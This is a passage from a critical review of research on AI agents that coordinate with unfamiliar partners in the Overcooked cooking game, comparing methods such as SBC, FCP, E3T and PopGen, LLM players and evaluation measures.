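State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), from 2026, gets different partners from a single kitchen by making some situations unattractive. The program picks a situation $\tilde s$ from earlier games and trains a partner that loses points for coming close to it:

$$\tilde r_t=r_t-\alpha\sum_{\tilde s}\frac{1}{\lVert s_{t+1}-\tilde s\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

The distance is between encodings of the whole kitchen, $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. For example, if the penalised situation places the partner in the top left corner of Coordination Ring, the partner may learn to carry onions counterclockwise.

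Only this partner has information about which situation carries the penalty, and only this partner loses points for it. The agent that will play with strangers trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, so it has to learn from their behaviour how to work with them.

Some situations are too important to avoid. A partner that stays away from dishes can't serve soup, and practice with it teaches the agent little. The program therefore estimates how much value is lost when a partner avoids each situation, $\Delta V(\tilde s)$, and picks situations with probability

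$$P(\tilde s)\propto e^{-\beta\,\Delta V(\tilde s)}.$$

During training, $\beta$ rises from 0 to 1. At first, all situations are equally likely. By the end, a situation that loses 2 more points than another comes up about a seventh as often.

### One agent or several specialists

Better practice partners don't help if the agent learns a compromise that suits none of them particularly well. Ni and colleagues show the problem in a small signalling game. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals, and Bob guesses the number. There are 24 ways to match the numbers to the signals one to one. Bob learns the true number after each of 16 rounds, so he can work out Alice's code as they play.

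As the pool of practice Alices grew, a single Bob trained with all of them increasingly failed to adapt. A set of specialised Bobs, with a program to choose among them, did better.

In Overcooked, Ni and colleagues group partners by how well they play together. The similarity of two trained pairs $A$ and $B$ is their cross-play score relative to their self-play scores:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{J(A,B)+J(B,A)}{J(A,A)+J(B,B)}.$$

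Here $J(A,B)$ is the score when the first cook comes from $A$ and the second from $B$. Two pairs that walk in opposite directions score badly when their cooks are mixed, so they tend to end up in different groups, each with its own specialist. *CooT* instead trains a single agent to predict, from records of earlier games with a partner, what that partner's best teammate would do.

### Seven methods under one protocol

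*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* compares SBC with four of the methods above and two simpler ones, IPPO and E3T. IPPO is plain self-play in which each cook updates its own policy. E3T trains the agent with a copy of itself that sometimes takes a random action (30% of the time in this experiment), so it needs no separate set of partners. The comparison doesn't include HSP or CECP.

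The cells below give the self-play score, then the cross-play score, over ten seeds per method.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 253 / 187 | 500 / 499 | 287 / 41 | 200 / 10 | 158 / 32 |
| FCP | 224 / 227 | 498 / 479 | 159 / 166 | 128 / 140 | 103 / 107 |
| MEP | 203 / 205 | 40 / 64 | 142 / 143 | 38 / 43 | 87 / 83 |
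| E3T | 234 / 165 | 229 / 226 | 181 / 98 | 176 / 105 | 121 / 38 |
| GAMMA | 181 / 182 | 240 / 240 | 143 / 142 | 108 / 129 | 66 / 74 |
| CEC | 221 / 219 | 283 / 251 | 203 / 175 | 112 / 81 | 82 / 52 |
| SBC | 257 / 256 | 500 / 493 | 333 / 316 | 193 / 160 | 246 / 168 |

SBC has the best cross-play score in four of the five kitchens. The paper says it leads in all five, but plain self-play scores 499 points to SBC's 493 in Asymmetric Advantages. The difference is too small to matter, but self-play's score confirms that separately trained agents can work together in that kitchen without any special method.

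The paper leaves Asymmetric Advantages out of its main table because cross-play scores there are generally high, but only three methods score high. GAMMA's 240 points equal 12 soups, which is close to the most a pair can deliver using one pot, while 500 points equal 25 soups and require both pots. GAMMA's self-play and cross-play scores are identical on this layout, so its agents are compatible with each other but share a poor routine.

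MEP's scores in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination are low even in self-play, which suggests its training failed. It used a population of only four partners, compared with FCP's 30, and might have worked better with a larger population or a smaller bonus.

FCP is the oldest method in this table designed for play with unfamiliar partners, yet it beats MEP, E3T and GAMMA in every kitchen in cross-play. CEC beats FCP only in Coordination Ring, by 9 points.

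### How fair the comparison is

The methods had very different amounts of practice.

| Method | Timesteps of training | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 30 million | 1 h 33 min per kitchen |
| E3T | 30 million | 1 h 40 min per kitchen |
| SBC | 30 million | 2 h 27 min per kitchen |
| MEP | 30 million | 2 h 42 min per kitchen |
| FCP | 30 million | 3 h 12 min per kitchen |
| GAMMA | 100 million | 6 h 33 min per kitchen |
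| CEC | 3 billion | 44 h 15 min for all kitchens together |

SBC performs best with one of the smallest training budgets, so extra training can't explain its lead. Its 30 million timesteps include training the penalised partners. FCP's figure seems to exclude its partners' training, since training ten pairs for 30 million timesteps each would take 300 million.

CEC's 3 billion timesteps produce one agent for all five kitchens, while the other methods train a new agent for each. But the paper lists only five procedural environments for CEC, based on the five test kitchens. If its agents trained on no more variety than that, the experiment doesn't test training in a wide range of kitchens.

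The settings also favour SBC because the researchers chose its penalty size and number of penalised situations separately for each kitchen, but followed the official implementations for the other methods. When the program picked the situations uniformly, SBC's cross-play score fell to 115 in Forced Coordination and 459 in Asymmetric Advantages, both below FCP's.

There is stronger evidence that the penalised partners themselves help. SBC also uses random actions and predictions of the partner's next move, both borrowed from E3T. Without the penalised partners, its average cross-play score over the five kitchens falls from 278.6 to 126.4. Its scores then match E3T's in every kitchen, as expected, because the two methods are then nearly the same.

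### The ranking changes with the partner

In cross-play, FCP beat E3T in all five kitchens. With real people, the order reversed. The state-blocking paper counted these deliveries per one-minute game:

| Method | Deliveries per game with people |
|---|---|
| SBC | 2.9 |
| E3T | 2.6 |
| MEP | 2.1 |
| FCP | 1.4 |
| GAMMA | 1.4 |
| IPPO | 1.2 |

E3T agents train with a partner that often takes pointless actions, which may prepare them for people who are new to the game, though the study didn't test this. A researcher choosing between FCP and E3T on cross-play alone would have picked FCP, which delivered about half as many soups with people as E3T did. SBC's lead over E3T is also much smaller with people than in cross-play.

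Teiletche and colleagues paired agents with scripted partners, each with a specific style of play, and looked at each agent's worst result across those partners. In their own method, PopGen, a language model writes the practice partners. It describes styles of play in words, such as a cook who specialises in taking onions to the pot, then turns each description into a program. Other models review how the program plays and suggest corrections.

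They compared it with self-play, FCP, MEP and CoMeDi. CoMeDi, Sarkar and colleagues' method, looks for partners that score badly with those already in the pool.

| Method | Average score with the worst scripted partner |
|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 |
| FCP | 0 |
| MEP | 2.3 |
| CoMeDi | 11.2 |
| PopGen | 31.2 |

PopGen's result varied greatly between its five runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6. Its average over all the scripted partners was also higher than CoMeDi's, but the error bars overlap. Agents trained with only one or two partner styles failed completely with at least one test partner, and the worst-case score rose sharply from three styles onwards.

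These test partners specialise in particular jobs, much like PopGen's practice partners, so the test suits the method. The researchers hid the test styles from the language model, so it couldn't simply copy them. They didn't test the agents with people.

### Language models as players

A language model can also play the game itself without being trained on it, because the rules can be given to it as text. The model usually chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and an ordinary program moves the character.

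ProAgent, a 2024 system, prompts the model to infer its teammate's intent before planning. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) gives the instructions for a version with burritos. They tell the model that its teammate can't communicate, and to guess the teammate's intent from their position, what they are holding and which stations are nearby.

Biswas and colleagues compared their trained agents with ProAgent, using GPT-6.1, in two Overcooked settings. The model played ten rounds of five episodes, each round with the same partner. Before each episode, it received a summary of the earlier ones, including what both cooks had picked up, chopped and delivered.

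In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), the agent also estimates how deeply its partner reasons. A level-0 player doesn't model its partner, a level-1 player assumes a level-0 partner, and so on. In Overcooked, the adaptive agent did better than agents fixed at one level when paired with either a simple planner or a population-trained agent. It mostly treated both partners as level 0, which is sensible for the planner because it follows its own plan without considering what its partner thinks.

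Calling a large language model at every decision is slow, so *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has the model write two decision trees instead. One predicts the partner's behaviour, and the other uses that prediction to choose an action. A person can read the trees to see why the agent acted as it did. The paper tests them in the five original kitchens with six kinds of partner, including FCP, MEP and behaviour-cloned agents.

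Models that play from images have more trouble. *VS-Bench* tested how well models from 2025 could predict a player's next action in Overcooked. OpenAI's o3 was right 40.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 22%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing among six actions. This was partly because the models misread the images. Even o3 correctly identified only 69.8% of the basic elements in them.

*DUOCOOK* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in 20 three-dimensional kitchens with chopping and several recipes. Some of the kitchens also have moving floors. Each episode has four orders. The model gets an overhead view of the kitchen and chooses actions and target cells while the game is paused.

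| Player | Orders completed | Valid commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.0% | 84.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 28.8% | 75.6% |
| Scripted player | 21.3% | not applicable |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 12.5% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.8% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 7.5% | 49.7% |

A command is valid if the action is possible and the target is the right station or a cell next to it. GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark beat the scripted player, even though it reads the true positions of all stations and the models have to find everything in the image. The models ran with reasoning set to low effort and played each kitchen once, so the scores may understate what they can do.

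In DuoCook, the same model controls both cooks. It makes a separate decision for each but never plays with a partner that makes decisions differently, so DuoCook doesn't test play with unfamiliar partners.

Hayler and colleagues paired different models in much smaller games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off at no penalty, or give up 5 points to show Bob the animal. With a stranger, showing the animal is best, because it guarantees a net 5 points and the two players haven't agreed on what the light means. A player deciding whether to press the recipe button in OvercookedV2 faces the same choice.

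Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each described its own reading as the natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, made the safe choice, so greater general ability didn't guarantee better coordination. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 paid to show the animal more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

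Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made things worse. GPT-5.2 went from paying in about 75% of cases to about 5%. Instead, it always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal.

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same short text of general principles for coordinating with strangers. With it, the different models consistently chose the guaranteed 5 points.

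## Judging whether a high score shows coordination

An agent that scores well with its training partner and badly with a stranger may lack coordination, but Gessler and colleagues give three possible reasons for the low score. One of the two agents may be a poor player. One may play well only in familiar situations, so that a partner with slightly different timing throws it off. Or the two may follow incompatible conventions. Gessler and colleagues consider only this last case a true coordination challenge.

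"OvercookedV2: Rethinking Overcooked for Zero-Shot Coordination" argues that most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the original game comes from poor state coverage, meaning the agents met too few of the possible game situations in training. It concludes that the original game isn't suitable for benchmarking zero-shot coordination.

### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues first show that a gap can appear in a game where the players have nothing to agree on. The game is a version of the cat-or-dog guessing game from the previous section, with the same payoffs for right and wrong guesses. Alice now presses one of $N$ buttons, and Bob sees which of $2N$ light bulbs comes on before guessing.

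If the buttons are numbered from 0, pressing button $a$ lights bulb $2a$ for a cat and bulb $2a+1$ for a dog. Button 3, for example, lights bulb 6 or bulb 7. An even-numbered bulb always means a cat, so Bob can be right every time, whichever button Alice prefers.

Agents from ten pairs trained by self-play did well with their own partners and badly with partners from other pairs. Each pair had settled on particular buttons, so each Bob had learned the meaning of only a few bulbs. If Bob guesses at random when an unfamiliar bulb lights up, the average payoff is 0 instead of 10. Gessler and colleagues also trained a Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. That Bob got a perfect score with every Alice.

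### Self-play from other agents' situations

The main experiment applies this idea to the five original kitchens, with a full view and the original rules. For each kitchen, Gessler and colleagues trained ten PPO agents by ordinary self-play and ten more with state augmentation, which works as follows:

1. The ten agents play with one another, and the program saves every tenth state from their games.
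2. Each agent trains with a copy of itself, but every episode starts from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. The agents play one another again and the program collects new states. The cycle runs ten times.

Both groups trained for the same number of timesteps, and no agent trained with an agent from another run. But the second group practised situations that arise between agents that haven't trained together. In Coordination Ring, for example, an agent might start an episode face to face with a cook walking the other way, and would have to learn to get out of that position.

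Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score, averaged over 500 episodes per pairing.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | Gap | With saved starting states | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 / 257 | 2 | 259 / 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 / 278 | 0 | 277 / 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 / 96 | 118 | 269 / 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 / 138 | 61 | 200 / 193 | 8 |
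| Counter Circuit | 163 / 59 | 104 | 184 / 140 | 44 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, some pairs of ordinary agents did as well as in self-play while others delivered almost nothing. With the saved starting states, no pairing failed completely.

### How far the results support the conclusion

The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank by 87%. It shrank by only 40% in Coordination Ring and 58% in Counter Circuit. These percentages understate the improvement, because self-play scores rose too. In Coordination Ring, cross-play scores more than doubled and reached 93% of what the ordinary agents had scored with their own partners.

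Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in skill. Several of the new agents in Coordination Ring found a faster routine that scores about 300 points, while others stayed near the old level. If five agents scored 215 in self-play and five scored 300, and a mixed pair did only as well as its weaker member, cross-play would average about 24 points below self-play even without any clash of conventions.

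A more serious problem is that the starting states came from games among the same ten agents that later met in the test, so each agent had practised in situations created by its future partners. All ten also drew on the same collection of states, which could push them towards the same habits. If most of the saved states showed cooks walking clockwise, every agent would practise that more. It would be cleaner to collect the states from one group of agents and use a separately trained group as test partners.

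The results in OvercookedV2 partly count against this objection. The same procedure left large gaps in its new layouts, so sharing states doesn't automatically give agents a shared convention. But a saved state shows which way a cook is facing, not what an onion on a counter is supposed to mean.

Unfamiliar situations are also hard to separate from clashing conventions. Suppose five of the ordinary agents in Coordination Ring walk clockwise and five counterclockwise. Of the 90 cross-play pairings, 40 would match. If these scored 214 and the rest scored zero, the average would be 95, close to the actual average of 96. The agreement may be a coincidence, but the original failures look much like a clash of directions. The clash creates the unfamiliar situation, and an agent that has practised getting out of it can cope with either direction. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn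 to resolve most of these clashes without training with an unfamiliar partner, but it does not rule out clashes among the ordinary agents.

The size of the gap also depends on how the agents were trained. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports results for ordinary self-play in the same five kitchens, using the same software library. In Forced Coordination, its agents scored 200 in self-play, almost the same as the 199 above, but only 10 in cross-play, compared with 138 above. These agents trained three times as long as the earlier ones, had memory, and had a quarter of the incentive to vary their actions. Longer training and less varied actions could both narrow the range of situations an agent encounters, which would fit the state-coverage explanation, but nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

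Agents that show no gap in Asymmetric Advantages may still be following a mediocre routine, as GAMMA's agents were. Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 278, which is about 14 soups, so they probably all used just one pot.

### The explanation that the 2019 study considered

Carroll and colleagues had already considered a version of this explanation. Their best agent trained with a model of human play, which behaves more randomly than a self-play partner. The agent may have done better only because this randomness led it into more situations, not because the model resembled people.

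"On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination" argues that greater robustness alone is unlikely to explain why agents trained with a human model scored higher with the human proxy than self-play agents did. Population-based training should make agents more robust than self-play does, but those agents also did badly with the proxy. Planning agents can work out what to do from any state, but they showed the same broad pattern.

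The first reason is weak because the population had only three agents, which may have shared habits. The planners are better evidence because they can handle unfamiliar states, but they ran in only two kitchens.

Carroll and colleagues also conceded that training on a wide enough set of states might recover most of the lost performance. They suggested training one agent to play in any kitchen layout, which later researchers did.

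The two studies tested agents with different partners, which helps reconcile their results. Gessler and colleagues paired agents with others trained in the same way, and most of the loss in score came from situations the agents hadn't trained on. An agent paired with a person may have trained extensively on a situation and still mispredict what the person will do next. Gessler and colleagues didn't test their improved agents with people or a human proxy, so it is unclear how much state coverage would help with human partners.

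### What the original game can still test

An agent that works with strangers has to handle unfamiliar situations. Gessler and colleagues played with the 2019 agents themselves. When they left dishes on several counters in Cramped Room, the agents stopped making progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept putting down and picking up the same onion. Cross-play between seeds may never produce such a situation, which is one reason we can learn little about playing with people from an almost zero gap in this kitchen.

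They also accept that the original game has been a challenging benchmark for ad hoc teamwork, where teammates vary more in skill and strategy. Their criticism applies mainly to using it for zero-shot coordination in the strict sense, where the aim is to avoid arbitrary conventions. A good score in the original game is weak evidence of that ability. It is better evidence that an agent can keep working when a partner behaves unexpectedly, provided the test partners do so.

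### Testing rare situations directly

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) tested Overcooked-AI agents with unit tests, which software developers use to check that a program gives the right result in a specific case. They listed situations that a partner might create, then turned each into a starting position where the right behaviour is obvious. The agent passes if it does the right thing within a time limit. Each situation has several versions with small changes, such as moving an object to another counter, because these can change what a trained agent does.

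| What the test varies | Example | What the agent should do | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of the kitchen | A finished soup is standing on a counter. | Pick it up and deliver it. | 86% |
| The partner | The agent is in the partner's way. | Move aside. | 95% |
| The partner, with memory supposedly needed | The partner has stopped playing. | Take over the partner's jobs. | 75% |

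No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The planner in the last column follows rules that people designed. Knott and colleagues used it to check that the tests were reasonable, since they expected it to be more robust than the trained agents even if its average score was lower.

The planner passed 75% of the tests meant to require memory, even though it has almost none. An agent can therefore pass most of these tests without remembering what its partner did. It may only need to start doing whatever job is left.

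These tests can also reverse a conclusion based on an average score. Knott and colleagues started some training episodes from states in recorded human games. This made the agents more robust but lowered their average reward in validation, so a researcher who chose agents by that average would have rejected the more robust ones.

Writing the tests takes judgement. An adversarial program can't just search for the partner that causes the lowest score, because a partner who stands in front of the serving hatch all game brings every agent's score to zero. The tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so Knott and colleagues stress that even a perfect result doesn't prove an agent is robust. In their preliminary tests with people, players differed so much that the researchers would have needed a huge number of participants to see the same failures.

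### Measuring how much the cooks depend on each other

Instead of looking for mistakes, a researcher can count how often one cook uses something the other has done. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, describe each action by the facts that must hold before it and the facts it makes true. Two actions by different cooks $i$ and $j$ are interdependent if

$$\text{add}(a_j^{\,t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{\,t+k}).$$

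Here $\text{add}$ is what cook $j$'s action makes true at timestep $t$, and $\text{pre}$ is what must be true for cook $i$'s action $k$ timesteps later. For example, putting an onion on a counter lets the partner pick it up.

The interaction is *constructive* if the object also contributes to the goal and the cooks don't just pass it back and forth. For example, handing over an onion is constructive if the partner puts it into a soup, but not if the partner returns it unused.

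Biswas and colleagues compared Forced Coordination, where the cooks must cooperate, with Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional. They recruited 36 people, including five for a pilot, to play with agents trained by FCP, MEP, HSP and another population-based method called COLE. In the table, an ignored offer is an item the person made available that the agent didn't use.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive handovers | Offers ignored |
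|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Forced Coordination, the score and the number of constructive handovers were strongly correlated ($r=0.81$). In Counter Circuit the correlation was weak ($r=0.19$), so a good score there is a poor indicator of how much the cooks relied on each other.

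The correlation is strong mostly because the Forced Coordination map requires four handovers for every soup. COLE's 56.9 points equal about 2.8 soups, which should take 11.4 handovers, and this matches the table. This is a good sign that the measure works, but it isn't a separate finding about the agents.

The share of offered items that an agent ignores also needs a baseline. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agent can't score without the person's items, it left about 40% of them unused, though some were probably surplus onions. The rates of 70% to 98% in Counter Circuit are meaningful because they are so much higher than 40%.

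The team also tried a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that stayed near the onions and passed them over the central counter. COLE ignored 89% of its offers and MEP 76%. HSP and FCP ignored all of them and scored zero. The partner stands in the lower corridor, where it blocks any agent whose usual route is all the way round the ring. The zeros may therefore come partly from the blocked route, which is another unfamiliar situation.

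The simulated results are less reliable than those with people. MEP has the same number of constructive handovers in self-play as with the human proxy in both kitchens, although its scores differ by 40 points. In self-play, COLE reportedly scored 200 in Forced Coordination with 30.4 handovers, but a score of 200 means ten soups, which need 40 handovers. The paper also describes the task as making three soups, which doesn't fit a score of 200.

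Players who coordinate well can still get a low count. The measure counts only interactions that involve an object, so stepping aside for a partner doesn't count. Two cooks who circle Counter Circuit smoothly, each carrying their own onions, may get a count of zero.

When Biswas and colleagues also added constructive handovers to the training reward, the agents made more of them, but their task scores stayed about the same. More handovers therefore don't necessarily make a better team, and a measure is no longer an independent check on agents once they are trained on it.

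### Event counts with scripted partners

Counting what each cook does can show where a team fails. Teiletche and colleagues paired their agents with scripted cooks that do only part of the job. In the kitchen they used, called Large Room, a cook has to start each pot by hand. The score includes points for completing subtasks, so a team can earn points without serving soup.

The table gives the agent's own actions per episode and the team's score.

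| Agent's training | What the partner does | Onions added | Pots started | Dishes fetched | Soups served | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play population | fills the pot | 0 | 0 | 22.5 | 0 | 12 |
| FCP | fills the pot | 0 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 12 |
| PopGen | fills the pot | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 36 |
| Self-play population | fills and starts the pot | 0 | 0 | 8.0 | 5.6 | 242 |
| PopGen | fills and starts the pot | 0.2 | 0.2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 341 |
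| PopGen | fetches dishes and serves | 5.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 53 |
| CoMeDi | fetches dishes and serves | 12.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 141 |

In the first row, the partner fills the pot but doesn't start it. The agent fetches a dish more than 22 times per episode and never serves anything. When the partner also starts the pot, the same agent serves between five and six soups. The agent was only failing to start the pot, which we couldn't tell from the score alone. The FCP agent also got 12 points with the first partner, but it fetched only about one dish per episode.

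The counts may also help explain why PopGen's team scores less than CoMeDi's with a partner who fetches dishes and serves. PopGen's agent adds about one onion for each pot it starts, while CoMeDi's adds about three. The current package allows soups with one ingredient, so PopGen's agent seems to be making smaller soups.

The self-play row is a weak baseline because its agent trained with four frozen partners from self-play pairs, none of which had learned to serve soup. Its failure shows how poor practice partners can hurt an agent, so it shouldn't be read as the best that ordinary self-play can achieve.

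### Reading one reported result

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports that its method, SBC, scored 168 in cross-play on Counter Circuit, while plain self-play scored 32. A reader can check the following before interpreting this difference.

| Check | Answer for this result | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One cook can do every job. | The score doesn't show that the cooks passed items or shared the work. |
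| Rules | Original game with a full view and 20 points per soup. The paper gives no episode length. | The average is 8.4 soups. Comparing it with other papers requires assuming the usual 400 timesteps. |
| Partners | Other runs of the same method. | SBC agents had SBC partners, so part of their lead may come from better partners. |
| Seeds | Ten per method, with standard deviations of 32 and 12. | The standard errors are roughly 10 and 4, so luck between runs can't explain a lead of 136. |
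| Score type | The paper describes bonuses only as a training aid. | The score should count deliveries alone. |
| Baseline | Plain self-play. | This is easy to beat, so stronger baselines matter more. |

Different rules can make scores impossible to compare. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) uses a "revised version" of Overcooked-AI with no interact action. Players earn 1 point for walking onto an onion and 10 more for walking into a pot. Each player loses 0.2 points for every action except staying still, and collisions carry a 2-point penalty. Nobody has to cook or serve soup, so scores in this version can't be compared with those in Counter Circuit.

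In the same paper, SBC had the highest average both with people and with partners trained by other methods, so its lead doesn't depend entirely on having SBC partners.

The choice of baseline changes the result most. SBC leads plain self-play by 136 points, but it leads FCP, which scored 107, by only 61. Gessler and colleagues' agents scored 140 in this kitchen after self-play from saved states. Their set-up was different, so comparing the two scores doesn't measure SBC's advantage, but the result suggests that practice in more situations could account for much of the improvement. To test this, a researcher could save states from SBC's training games, start ordinary self-play from them, and see how much of SBC's lead remains.

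A high score should also be compared with what one cook could score alone. Under the original rules, a lone cook can leave two onions on the central counter, carry a third onion around to the pots, and fill one pot while the other pot cooks. With no wasted moves, this produces a soup about every 49 timesteps, with the first delivery at timestep 83. The cook doesn't need to refill a pot at the end, so the eighth soup can arrive at timestep 397, for a total of 160 points.

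SBC's cross-play score is therefore only slightly higher than a perfect lone cook's, so the score alone can't rule out that one agent did all the work. Both agents may still have contributed, since trained agents waste moves and a second cook can easily block the ring. Counting each cook's onions and deliveries would help settle this, as would testing the agent alone in the kitchen.

In Forced Coordination, SBC scored 160 in cross-play, which is also about eight soups. The cooks must have made about 32 successful handovers to get that score.
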